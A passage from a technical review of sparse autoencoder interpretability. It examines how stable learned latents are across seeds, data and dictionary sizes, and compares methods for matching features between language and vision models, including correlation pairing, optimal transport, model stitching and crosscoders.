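| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The older penalty method gives by far the most reproducible latents and the worst reconstruction. Lim and colleagues found that stability fell much more steeply as *k* rose in Pythia-70M, from 64 per cent of latents at *k* = 64 to 56 per cent at *k* = 128 and 3 per cent at *k* = 256. Most latents at *k* = 256 were dead, but even among the live ones only about 16 per cent were stable. Qwen-Scope uses TopK throughout, so its latents probably depend more on the seed than those of a penalised dictionary would.

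### More data, and what it cannot fix

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) examined how many activations a dictionary needs before its entries settle, comparing dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction converged early, as measured by how well the model predicted text when the reconstruction replaced the original activation. Scores ran from 0 (the activation deleted) to 1 (the original model). For BatchTopK, a version of TopK that sets the limit per batch instead of per token, the dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B trailed the reference by an average of 0.007 at 5 million tokens and 0.002 at 25 million.

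The latents themselves took much longer. Ghosh and colleagues used Paulo and Belrose's strict rule. They also counted the latents that had the same partner in both the encoder and decoder pairings, however dissimilar the two latents were.

| Tokens (Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK) | Both pairings agree | Strict match with the reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
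| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Agreement on a partner doesn't by itself show that two latents respond to the same thing. In one weakly aligned pair, from a ReLU dictionary, the small-data latent responds to the word "average" and nearby statistics, while its partner responds to mathematical formatting such as LaTeX code. Qwen3-8B had even fewer strict matches, 18 per cent at 50 million tokens. Two runs on 500 million tokens wouldn't match perfectly either, so lack of data explains only part of the shortfall from 100 per cent. Still, a good reconstruction score clearly doesn't show whether the entries will last.

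Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under four conditions, the difference between the directions of a dictionary trained on a random fraction of the data and those of one trained on all of it shrinks to zero as the data grow. Both runs must have the same objective, the average loss on the sample must approach the loss on the whole distribution, and training must reach the minimum. The fourth condition, identifiability, requires that all dictionaries with the lowest possible loss have the same encoder and decoder directions, apart from their order, and that any dictionary with clearly different directions does worse by some fixed margin.

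The plane with evenly spread data and *k* = 2 violates identifiability, since every rotation of the three arrows has zero loss. More data would not make two runs agree. Real training may also miss the minimum. Paulo and Belrose blame the many local optima in the loss, where a run can get stuck.

Two runs should agree on when each latent is active as well as on its direction, because a catalogue records both. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well while activating different latents on the same input. In two TopK runs on Pythia-160M, matched directions had an average similarity of 0.81, but only about 40 per cent of the latents active on a token in either run were active in both.

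Classical dictionary learning has a condition that rules this out, which Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) review in *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency*. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that one is a combination of the others. If the spark is more than 2*k*, there is at most one way to build an activation exactly from *k* directions. The three arrows in the plane have a spark of 3, so the guarantee covers *k* = 1 but not *k* = 2.

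### Bigger dictionaries have different entries

A cataloguer also has to choose how many latents to train, and the choice changes what they respond to. In feature splitting, several narrow latents in a larger dictionary replace one general latent in a smaller one. In absorption, the general latent remains but fails to activate in some cases where it should. Paulo and Belrose give an example from work by David Chanin and colleagues, in which a dictionary has one latent for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". The general latent may then fail to activate on "lion". Training for sparsity favors this because, if the "lion" direction already includes the starts-with-L part, one active latent can represent both features. The label "starts with L" would then seem correct even though the latent had unchecked exceptions.

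In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask and colleagues concluded more broadly that sparse autoencoders do not find a single set of basic features that every good dictionary would contain, whatever its size. They showed that latents change with dictionary size and that a second sparse autoencoder, trained on the first one's decoder directions, can break latents down into more specific parts. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an online post, reports that a larger dictionary contains some latents similar to those of a smaller one and others that are entirely new. If this is right, a catalogue of features has no natural level of detail, and its entries depend partly on the dictionary size that researchers chose.

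*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* argues the opposite. It predicts that if a fixed set of basic features exists, larger dictionaries will recover more of them, starting with the most common, so many latents in a small dictionary should persist in every larger one. The test used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents. About 70 per cent of the directions in a 4,096-latent dictionary had a match, again at 0.7, in each of five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions.

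The theory also predicts that a general latent lost to splitting will return once the dictionary is large enough. This happened for text beginning with the letter "a", where the best latent got worse as the dictionary grew and then improved again at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries had the same *k* as the largest ones, which suggests that too small a *k* causes much of the splitting. Raising *k* may therefore reduce splitting, but it also makes TopK latents depend more on the seed.

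These results weaken the claim that everything changes with size, but they aren't conclusive. The experiments varied size and data but not the seed, and an embedding of a whole text may be easier to decompose than a language model's activation for one token. Nearly a third of the small dictionary's directions also failed to persist. In language models, the effect of size on seed dependence is mixed. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between seeds in larger dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues found that increasing the number of latents from 16K to 65K cut the share of unstable latents from 22 to 9 per cent at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6 to 47 per cent at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

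Common latents are somewhat more reproducible than rare ones, but frequency is a poor guide to whether an individual latent will recur in another run. Paulo and Belrose found many unmatched latents that are active more often than those that recur in every run.

### Plausible labels for an untrained network

A plausible label does not guarantee that a taxonomy entry reflects something the model learned. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues showed that latents in sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights can receive plausible automatic labels. A random network turns different words into different vectors, so a latent can respond to a particular word or group of words even though the network has learned nothing about them.

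Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the random-network control with GPT-2. Latents from the random network could still get high label scores, but the share that was stable fell sharply, while the trained network kept a large stable group over a wide range of matching thresholds. A high label score therefore can't show that training produced a feature, and a high reappearance probability is better evidence. A stable latent may still do nothing in the model, because matching latents by direction and activity doesn't test whether the model uses them.

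### Ways to get more stable entries

Several teams have tried to make runs more consistent by constraining what they can learn. One way is to restrict where the directions can point, which could help if runs diverge because many sets of directions fit a region equally well. Thomas Fel and colleagues do this with archetypal sparse autoencoders, in which each direction must be a weighted average of the data. They developed the method for vision models and found that it improved stability, but Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstructions from it on text.

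Any single run misses some recurring features, and pooling several runs addresses this. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the directions from several runs, dropped near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probability and briefly trained a dictionary made from them. It explained about as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and had slightly better label scores (0.85 against 0.82), but did slightly worse on two tests of removing specific information. During the final training, some latents moved back towards lower reappearance probabilities, so directions that recur less often must help somewhat with reconstruction. The main drawback is having to train several dictionaries instead of one, but a fairly small number is enough.

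Weight regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, which is meant to discourage latents that contribute little. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried it on TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M. Strictly shared features rose from under 2 per cent of live latents to about 35 per cent, and steering with a latent changed the output in the expected way 13 per cent of the time instead of 6. But about 90 per cent of the latents died, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in one dictionary, and the labelling model produced no valid label for 115 of the 300 remaining latents they sampled. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the gain comes from the smaller dictionary, but they didn't test this.

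Their baseline was also unusually poor. Without the penalty, fewer than 10 per cent of latents had a decoder match above 0.7, whereas Lim and colleagues got 64 per cent at the same layer of the same model with half as many latents and no penalty. Other training choices can apparently matter as much as the penalty.

Runs can also differ in which latents are active. To reduce this difference, Nelson and colleagues let latents take negative values, so that a dictionary no longer needs two latents for opposite directions. In Pythia-160M this raised the overlap in active latents between runs from 40 to 63 per cent, with slightly worse reconstruction. A more elaborate encoder made runs match almost perfectly on artificial data but reduced the overlap to 38 per cent on Pythia.

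Wang and colleagues address the arbitrary order of latents with a method close to the Matryoshka training used for Gemma Scope 2.

There are too many existing dictionaries to retrain each one many times, but it may be possible to flag the entries that are unlikely to reappear, using little more compute than a single run. Lim and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict stability from six statistics of one run, the most informative of which was how close a latent's direction lies to its ten nearest neighbours. Given one stable and one unstable latent from Pythia-70M, the classifier ranked them correctly 87 per cent of the time. It did nearly as well on larger Pythia models without being retrained, and reached 77 per cent on GPT-2 after they rescaled the statistics. These results cover only the easy cases, because Lim and colleagues left out latents that recurred in some runs but not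 others.

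## How are features in different models matched, and how many match?

Researchers usually match features across models by running the same text through both and looking for latents that are active in the same places. Paulo and Belrose could compare the directions of latents because both of their dictionaries described the same model, but directions from two separately trained models are not comparable in this way. Estimates of how much models share range from about 1 per cent of neurons to most of a dictionary's latents, partly because researchers count matches differently.

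### Matching by activity, step by step

Take two models, A and B, each with its own dictionary. Matching them takes five steps.

1. Run both models on the same text and record the value of every latent on every token.
2. Align the tokens, so that each value from A has a counterpart from B.
3. Correlate each latent of A with each latent of B over all the tokens.
4. Use the correlations to pair the latents.
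5. Repeat the comparison on something that should not match, and see how much lower the scores are.

Aligning the tokens is trivial if both models use the same tokenizer, as they do in all the correlation studies of language models below. It is harder if one model splits "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness" and the other splits it into "unhapp" and "iness". One solution is to compare whole words, for example by taking each latent's highest value within the word. This loses detail, because a latent for "un" at the start of a word and a latent for "ness" at the end would look alike in this word.

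If latent *i* of A has the value *aᵢ* on a token and latent *j* of B has the value *bⱼ*, their Pearson correlation is

*ρᵢⱼ* = E[(*aᵢ* − *μᵢ*)(*bⱼ* − *μⱼ*)] / (*σᵢσⱼ*),

where E is the average over all tokens, and *μ* and *σ* are each latent's mean and standard deviation. The correlation is 1 if the two latents rise and fall in exact proportion, even if one has much larger values, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Tokens on which only one of them is active pull it down. *SharedSAE* deliberately keeps those tokens in the calculation, since dropping them would hide a real disagreement.

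Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, score each latent by its maximum pairwise Pearson correlation, which is its correlation with the best partner available:

*mᵢ* = max over *j* of *ρᵢⱼ*.

Several latents of A can have the same best partner in B, and starting from B instead can give a different answer.

### Two matches or one?

Suppose A has latents a1 and a2, B has latents b1 and b2, and a pair counts as a match if its correlation is at least 0.8.

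| | b1 | b2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a1 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| a2 | 0.81 | 0.30 |

The best match for both a1 (0.82) and a2 (0.81) is b1. Best-match pairing therefore counts both of A's latents as matched, even though neither is paired with b2.

One-to-one assignment allows each latent only one partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the assignment with the highest total correlation. Here there are only two possible assignments. Pairing a1 with b1 and a2 with b2 gives 0.82 + 0.30 = 1.12, while pairing a1 with b2 and a2 with b1 gives 0.75 + 0.81 = 1.56. The algorithm picks the second, even though it separates a1 and b1, the most strongly correlated pair in the table. In that assignment, only a2–b1 reaches 0.8, so the count drops from two to one.

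*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which studies how deleting some of a model's weights changes its dictionary, applies three matching rules. Its main measure is the share of mutual nearest neighbours, pairs in which each latent is the other's best match. It also uses greedy matching, which takes the strongest pair first and then the strongest remaining pair. The mutual rule is the most conservative of the three, since greedy matching always includes the mutual pairs and may add more.

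| Rule | Pairs formed | Matches at 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best match, starting from A | a1–b1, a2–b1 | a1 and a2 |
| Best match, starting from B | b1–a1, b2–a1 | b1 |
| Best one-to-one assignment | a1–b2, a2–b1 | a2–b1 |
| Greedy one-to-one | a1–b1, a2–b2 | a1–b1 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | a1–b1 | a1–b1 |

Whether one-to-one or best-match pairing is more accurate depends on what the latents represent. If model A splits one feature into latents a1 and a2 while model B keeps it whole as b1, both of A's latents have a counterpart, and one-to-one pairing misses one of them. If a1 and a2 are different features that b1 merely overlaps with, best-match pairing counts too many matches. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two rules produced nearly identical sets of matched latents between seeds of one model (the overlap divided by the union was 0.978). But those sets came from directions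 in a single space, and the rules might not agree as closely between different models.

### Checking against chance

A best-partner score needs a baseline because it is the highest of many scores. With hundreds of thousands of candidates, some feature in model B will correlate to some degree with almost any feature in model A.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compare neurons between models, using a rotated copy of the other model as a baseline. They multiply the activations of a layer in the other model by a random matrix, which produces mixtures of that layer's neurons. A neuron's score is its highest correlation with any of the real neurons minus its highest correlation with any of the mixtures. The mixtures contain the same information as the real neurons, so a neuron scores well only if it resembles a single neuron in the other model more than it resembles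 arbitrary combinations.

Another baseline shuffles the order of the inputs for one of the models. This destroys any correspondence but leaves each unit as sparse as before, so it shows how high scores get from sparsity and searching for the best match alone. Shuffling the pairs after matching instead tests whether the pairing matters for some later measurement, such as the similarity of the two spaces, but not whether any particular pair is a good one.

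### Matching by weights or by labels

Features can be matched without any text by comparing the dictionaries' weights. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) matched dictionaries at different layers of Gemma 2 this way, pairing latents one-to-one to minimise the squared distance between their weight vectors. The weights were first rescaled by each latent's JumpReLU threshold, because activations grow from layer to layer. As a check, a language model compared the labels of matched latents. It rated almost none as having the same meaning in the first ten layers, and more in later layers.

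Comparing feature directions works within a model because every layer writes to the same residual stream. It can also work between a model and its pruned or fine-tuned copy. For two separately trained models, the comparison is meaningless unless one first finds a map between their spaces. Even in a shared space, comparing weights can give the opposite result from comparing activity. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two dictionaries can both reconstruct activations perfectly while containing a pair of latents with identical directions that are never active together, or a pair with perpendicular directions that are always active together.

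Matching features by label avoids the problems caused by differing spaces and tokenizers, and a catalogue could do it with little work, but any fault in the labels carries over to the matches. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, found that pairing features by meaning worked well in some cases and poorly in others, so they used correlations instead.

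### Optimal transport

Suvorikova and colleagues match dictionaries with optimal transport, a method for finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. It can record that one latent corresponds to two, which best-match pairing and one-to-one assignment cannot. They weight each latent by its share of the dictionary's total energy, where a latent's energy is the average of its squared value. A transport plan divides all of each latent's weight among the latents of the other dictionary. Each unit of weight moved between two latents adds 2(1 − *s*) to the plan's total, where *s* is their similarity. If *s* measures activity, it is like a correlation but without subtracting the means. The method chooses the plan with the lowest total, including a small penalty that keeps the solution smooth.

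Suppose one dictionary has a latent for crashes, and another splits it into a latent for car crashes, with 60 per cent of the energy, and one for market crashes, with 40 per cent. If the two new latents are never active together, their similarities to the original are √0.6 ≈ 0.77 and √0.4 ≈ 0.63, so pairwise matching with a threshold of 0.8 finds no match. The transport plan correctly describes the split, sending 60 per cent of the original latent's weight to the car-crash latent and 40 per cent to the market-crash latent. Suvorikova and colleagues prove a similar result for absorption. If a specific latent has taken over 30 per cent of a general latent's energy, the plan sends it that 30 per cent.

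These results hold for small groups of latents in isolation. In a full dictionary, all the latents compete for the same partners. The method must also assign all the weight, so even a latent with no counterpart gets partners, and only the high matching cost shows that they are bad. The experiments covered four language models but compared only dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds. Comparing activity does not require a shared space, so the method should extend to different models, but its results there are unknown.

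*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) uses transport differently, to measure the distance between two individual latents. It represents each latent by the contexts in which it is most active, weighted by its activation in each, and calculates how far one set of contexts would have to move to become the other. Two latents can therefore be close without ever being active on the same token, provided that their contexts are similar. Measuring the distance between contexts requires a common space. The paper compares layers within one model, so it uses that model's own activations. Between two models, the result would depend on which model's activations were used.

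### Fitting a linear map between models

Model stitching looks for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained two maps together for pairs of models from the same family, *U* from the small model up to the large one and *V* from the large one down. If *x* and *y* are the two models' activations on the same token, the loss is (apart from constant factors)

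‖*U*(*x*) − *y*‖² + ‖*V*(*y*) − *x*‖² + *α*‖*V*(*U*(*x*)) − *x*‖² + *α*‖*U*(*V*(*y*)) − *y*‖².

The first half makes the maps accurate, and the second half makes each undo the other.

The maps were tested by running a text through the first part of one model, mapping the activation across, and letting the other model finish the computation. Going from Gemma 2 9B to 2B gave a next-token loss 8 per cent above that of the 2B model on its own. Going from 2B to 9B gave a loss 39 per cent above that of the 9B model on its own, so the larger model depends on information that the map could not recover from the smaller one.

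Chen and colleagues also transferred whole feature dictionaries between models. They mapped the larger model's activations into the smaller model's space, ran the smaller model's sparse autoencoder on them, and mapped the reconstructions back. From Gemma 2 2B to 9B, this left between 21 and 42 per cent of the variance unexplained. Part of the loss is unavoidable, since a dictionary from a 2,304-dimensional space can span at most 2,304 of the larger model's 3,584 dimensions. In a pair of Pythia models, however, starting training from a transferred dictionary reduced the computation needed to reach high levels of variance explained by 30 to 50 per cent. Directions that make a model answer in another language transferred well between the Gemma models for some languages and hardly at all for others.

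A good map shows that one model's features are represented linearly in the other. This is weaker than a match between latents, because the map may combine several of the second model's features into one direction. It also doesn't show whether the second model uses that direction.

### Comparing whole spaces

Some measures compare the overall arrangement of features rather than matching them individually. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all pairs of items within each model and correlates the two lists. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each space to its main dimensions, finds the linear combinations that correlate best across the two, and averages the correlations. Rotating a space doesn't affect either measure, so both work between models. SVCCA is more lenient because it allows one space to be stretched to fit the other,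 whereas RSA gives a high score only if the relative distances are similar.

A high score does not show which features are shared, or whether any are. In the sheet-of-paper example, turning the three arrows by 60 degrees replaced every latent but left the plane unchanged.

*What, Where, and How* uses a fixed list of concepts instead of dictionaries, with 58 concepts from the programming language Python and 57 from Rust. For a `for` loop, it finds the neurons that are active on every prompt containing one, then removes those that are also active when the word "for" appears elsewhere, such as in a comment. The share that remains measures how much of the activity is specific to the concept. Ranking the concepts by this share gave similar results in two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the share peaked 12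 to 13 layers later in Qwen than in DeepSeek, so comparing layers with the same number could miss much of the agreement. This method also cannot find features for concepts that are not on the list.

### Few neurons match

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) correlated the activations of every pair of neurons across five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed, over 100 million tokens. They found that 1 to 5 per cent of neurons were universal, meaning they consistently activated on the same inputs as a neuron in the other models. Most of these had a clear interpretation and fell into a few families. Some had recognisable functions, such as switching off an attention head or raising or lowering the confidence of the model's next-token prediction.

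Nandan and colleagues repeated the exercise on five GPT-2 Small models, using 5 million tokens. They called a neuron universal if its correlation exceeded the rotated baseline by 0.5. Three-quarters of the way through training, 5.7 per cent of neurons were universal. This share depends heavily on the cut-off, rising to 11.3 per cent at 0.4 and falling to 2.4 per cent at 0.6. More than 80 per cent of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint.

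They also found that switching off the universal neurons changed the model's predictions considerably, and they report that switching off all the others changed them little. The second result is hard to believe as it stands, because the others make up about 94 per cent of the neurons in the MLP layers. It would need an independent check before anyone concluded that the few universal neurons are responsible for most of the MLP layers' effect on predictions.

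Models could have much in common despite such low figures. If networks store their features in superposition, most neurons represent mixtures of features, and two networks could mix exactly the same features differently.

### Pythia and Mamba

Sparse autoencoders should undo the mixing, and their latents do match far more often than neurons. Wang and colleagues compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a 130-million-parameter Mamba model, which has no attention heads and instead carries information forward in a state that it updates at each token. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 latents on the activations after every layer of both models, 12 in Pythia and 24 in Mamba, and ran the autoencoders on 1 million tokens of web text. For each Pythia latent, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the best match.

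The mean best correlation was 0.74, and more than 30 per cent of Pythia's latents had a match with a correlation above 0.95. The same comparison found almost no matches for neurons.

Wang and colleagues also ran two controls for the 0.74 score. Comparing Pythia with another Pythia trained from a different seed gave 0.76, and comparing two sets of dictionaries for the same Pythia gave 0.81. So retraining only the dictionaries lowers the score by 0.19 from a perfect 1, retraining the model as well lowers it by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by just 0.02 more. That last drop is probably slightly understated, because Mamba's 24 layers offered twice as many candidates as Pythia's 12. Even so, most of the apparent difference between Pythia and Mamba comes from the dictionaries.

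Matched latents also tended to be at the same relative depth in the two models. A latent at layer 4 of Pythia's 12 was most likely to match one around layer 8 of Mamba's 24.

Latents with correlations near 1 mostly responded to a single token, such as a particular word, suffix or punctuation mark. More complex latents usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8, often because the two latents in a pair shared a theme but differed in which examples activated them most. Latents below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. GPT-4o's complexity ratings also showed that better-matched latents tended to be simpler. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore keep the latents for individual words but drop many of those for abstract ideas. A threshold low enough to include the abstract ones would let in more false matches.

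### A matched fifth and a similar space

Lan and colleagues distinguished how many latents have a partner from how similarly the partnered latents are arranged. They paired each latent with its most correlated counterpart. They then dropped pairs whose strongest tokens were punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no keyword in common among their top five tokens, pairs with a correlation below 0.1, and cases where several latents had the same partner. Usually about 20 per cent of the pairs remained. They put the decoder directions of the remaining pairs in matching order and compared the two sets with SVCCA and RSA.

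| Comparison | Pairs kept | SVCCA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 1 2B and its chat version, layer 12 | About 50% | 0.84 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 11, and Gemma 2 9B, layer 21 | Typically 20% | 0.70 |
| Llama 3 8B (chat) and Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 7% | 0.3 |
| Pythia-70M, two dictionary seeds, same layer | 2–4% | 0.38 on average |

For the two Gemma 2 models, random pairings of the same latents scored only 0.009, so the correlation pairing found a real correspondence. RSA gave the correlation pairing a much lower score of 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairings. The features are therefore arranged similarly in the two models if we allow for considerable stretching, but the distances between them are not closely preserved.

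The 0.70 applies only to the 20 per cent of latents that passed the filters. That 20 per cent is itself a rough measure of overlap. The minimum correlation of 0.1 is very lenient, so some of the latents that passed may be poor matches, while the filters also remove good matches, such as latents for the same punctuation mark or the parts of a split feature. The sample of text was also small. The "crash" latent in Gemma Scope is active on about one token in 1,500, so it would be active only about 15 times in the 22,500 tokens used for Gemma, compared with nearly 700 times in a sample the size of Wang and colleagues'.

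In the last row of the table, two dictionaries for the same model scored lower than dictionaries for two different Gemma models. Lan and colleagues attribute this to the quality of these dictionaries, which they trained themselves on 100 million tokens, while the public Pythia dictionaries were trained on about 8 billion. A low score between two models can therefore result from badly trained dictionaries as easily as from a difference between the models.

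Groups of latents about one subject were also arranged similarly in some pairs of models. Between layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 5 of Pythia-160M, SVCCA similarity was 0.83 for 24 latents about emotions and 0.72 for 32 latents about countries, compared with about 0.15 for shuffled pairs. Between Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, the latents about countries scored 0.39, which was not significantly higher than the score for shuffled pairs.

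### Universal dimensions in vision models

In the largest comparison so far, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) showed 22,248 photographs of objects to 162 image models. For each model, they measured how similarly it represented every pair of photographs just before its output, then broke these similarities down into 50 dimensions, without using sparse autoencoders. Each dimension gives every photograph a number, so a dimension with high values for animals can be compared directly between models, whatever their internal axes.

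They then used the Hungarian algorithm to match the 50 dimensions of each network one to one with those of every other. Each dimension received a universality score, which is its average agreement (squared cosine similarity) with its partners in the other 161 networks, corrected for chance by shuffling the photographs. Scores for the 8,100 dimensions ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. Repeated runs on a single network typically agreed at 0.84, so the highest score was about 64 per cent of the achievable maximum.

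For 1,059 of the dimensions, human raters looked at the photographs with the highest values. They found no common theme for 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions and 4 per cent of the most universal ones. The themes of the highly universal dimensions were mostly kinds of object rather than colours or textures.

Mahner and colleagues also measured how much each dimension contributed to the network's own table of similarities. Universal dimensions contributed no more than the others (the correlation was 0.01). A catalogue limited to universal features would therefore be easy to read but would leave out much of what any one network represents.

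### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks' representations of the world converge as the networks get larger and learn from more data, even if one network learns from text and another from images. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of ideal forms. If it were fully true, a single catalogue of features could eventually cover models of every kind.

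Huh and colleagues' main evidence came from a measure called mutual nearest neighbours, which they applied to whole inputs instead of latents. They used 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten others that a language model represented most similarly. The score is the average fraction of entries that the two lists share. Better language models agreed more with vision models.

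Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that 1,024 items are too few to test the hypothesis. If a collection contains only a handful of cars, a car's nearest neighbours in both models will be those cars, because nothing else is closer. In a collection of millions, the nearest neighbours in the vision model may be cars photographed from the same angle, while those in the language model may be captions that name the same make. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million.

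In the same test, agreement within pairs of vision models and within pairs of language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62, so the size of the collection does not explain the collapse. Agreement between text and images held steady when the number of neighbours was always 1 per cent of the collection's size. Vision and language models therefore agree on broad categories but not on the order within them. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words. Better language models had tended to agree more with vision models, but this trend levelled off when Koepke and colleagues added recent models and measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

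These results describe how models arrange inputs, so they do not count features directly. They suggest that a catalogue covering both text and image models would work for broad categories such as "car" but fail for finer distinctions. A catalogue covering only language models is more promising. On captions of the same photographs, six language models from different families agreed on the fine ordering within a category, with scores of 0.94 to 0.98.

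### What else can make two latents match

Two latents can correlate strongly even if neither model has learned anything of note. Models with the same tokenizer receive identical tokens, so latents that respond only to the token "crash" will correlate across them. Dictionaries of untrained networks contain many latents of this kind. Lan and colleagues checked for this by comparing Pythia-70M with a copy that had random weights. They found little similarity, and only 1 per cent of pairs survived the filters. This is reassuring, although trained dictionaries of the same quality kept only 2 to 4 per cent. A stricter test would correlate each latent with the tokens themselves. If the presence of "crash" correlates with a latent's activity at 0.95, any model that receives the token could contain a matching latent.

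Features may also match because the models were trained on the same text. Pythia and Mamba were both trained on the Pile, a public collection, and the GPT-2 models were trained on the same data as one another. These experiments show that a feature persists when the random seed or architecture changes, but not that a model trained on different text would have it. In vision models, Mahner and colleagues found that differences in training data, architecture, objective and size did not account for universality, which is evidence against shared data being the whole explanation there.

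Matching also depends on the text used to train the dictionaries. If dictionaries recover the most common features first, as *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* predicts, two dictionaries trained on different texts should share mainly the features that are common in both texts. In the paper's tests, such dictionaries overlapped much more than the results of principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. Those directions usually did not overlap at all between texts, and the overlap was never more than 15 per cent. A rare feature could therefore be present in both models and still go unmatched because one dictionary never learned it.

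The text used for the comparison can also make different features appear to match. Suppose every crash in the text is a stock market crash. A latent for the word "crash" in one model and a latent for market crashes in the other would be active on the same tokens and correlate almost perfectly. Adding a few reports of car crashes would reveal the difference. Matches are more convincing if they also hold on text from a different source, preferably chosen to include cases that distinguish similar features.

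Finally, latents that are active together may have different effects. Suvorikova and colleagues define the causal similarity of two latents by removing each one's contribution and comparing the changes in the model's output. If the rest of the model responds linearly, this similarity equals the similarity of their activity multiplied by the cosine between their effects on the output. Latents that are rarely active together therefore cannot have a high causal similarity, but latents that are always active together can have any value, including a negative one if they push the output in opposite directions. For latents in different models, a researcher could steer each model with its own latent and compare the results. This takes more work than computing a correlation, but it also tests whether the two latents do the same thing.

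## Can several models share one feature dictionary?

Researchers can train one dictionary for several models at once, so that, for example, latent 8319 in one model corresponds by design to latent 8319 in the others. The most successful attempt so far covers four small language models and reconstructs their activations nearly as well as four separate dictionaries do. But joint training pushes the models' latents to agree, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a common feature than agreement between separately trained dictionaries.

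### Crosscoders

Random seeds limit how well separately trained dictionaries can match, whereas a dictionary trained on two models together has to find one set of latents that suits both. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) argue similarly in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* that one could in theory group the latents of separate dictionaries by their activity after training, but that the randomness of training makes this difficult, while joint training groups them from the start.

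Their method, the crosscoder, trains one dictionary on several sets of activations. These can come from different layers of one model, as in Gemma Scope 2, or from different models. If *xₘ* is model *m*'s activation on a piece of text, the crosscoder computes a single set of latent values from all the models together:

*f* = ReLU(Σₘ *Eₘxₘ* + *b*).

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each model then has its own decoder, which rebuilds its activation as *x̂ₘ* = *Dₘf* + *bₘ*. So a latent has one value but a separate direction in each model. The loss, apart from a constant that sets the strength of the second term, is

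Σₘ ‖*xₘ* − *x̂ₘ*‖² + Σᵢ *fᵢ* Σₘ ‖*dᵢₘ*‖,

where *dᵢₘ* is the direction of latent *i* in model *m*. The second term charges each latent for the length of its direction in every model. If a latent only helps to reconstruct model A, training shrinks its direction in model B towards zero, which is why researchers also use crosscoders to find differences between models. The latents that turn out to be exclusive to one model are often hard to interpret, because they tend to be polysemantic and active on many tokens, as Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*.

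The main drawback of a crosscoder for a catalogue is that its encoder sums over all the models, so computing a latent's proper value for one model requires running all the others on the same text. *SharedSAE* reports that a crosscoder trained on four language models explained 57 per cent of the variance on average, but only 23 per cent for Gemma 3 1B.

### Universal sparse autoencoders and SPARC

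The universal sparse autoencoder (USAE) gives each model its own encoder and decoder. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) pick one model at random at each training step. That model's encoder turns its activation into a sparse code *z*, and every decoder reconstructs its own model's activation from *z*. The loss is the sum of the reconstruction errors. After training, each model can use the dictionary without the others.

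They trained a USAE with 6,144 latents on three image models, DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT classifier. More than 1,000 latents were active about equally often in all three. But when a latent was active on an image patch in one model, it was active on the same patch in all three only 27 to 34 per cent of the time on average.

Between 23 and 38 per cent of the latents had a counterpart, defined as a cosine similarity above 0.5, in a dictionary trained on only one of the models. Thasarathan and colleagues take this low overlap as a sign that universal training finds concepts that separate training may miss. The low overlap could also reflect ordinary variation between runs, since their baseline was a set of random vectors rather than a second dictionary trained with a different seed.

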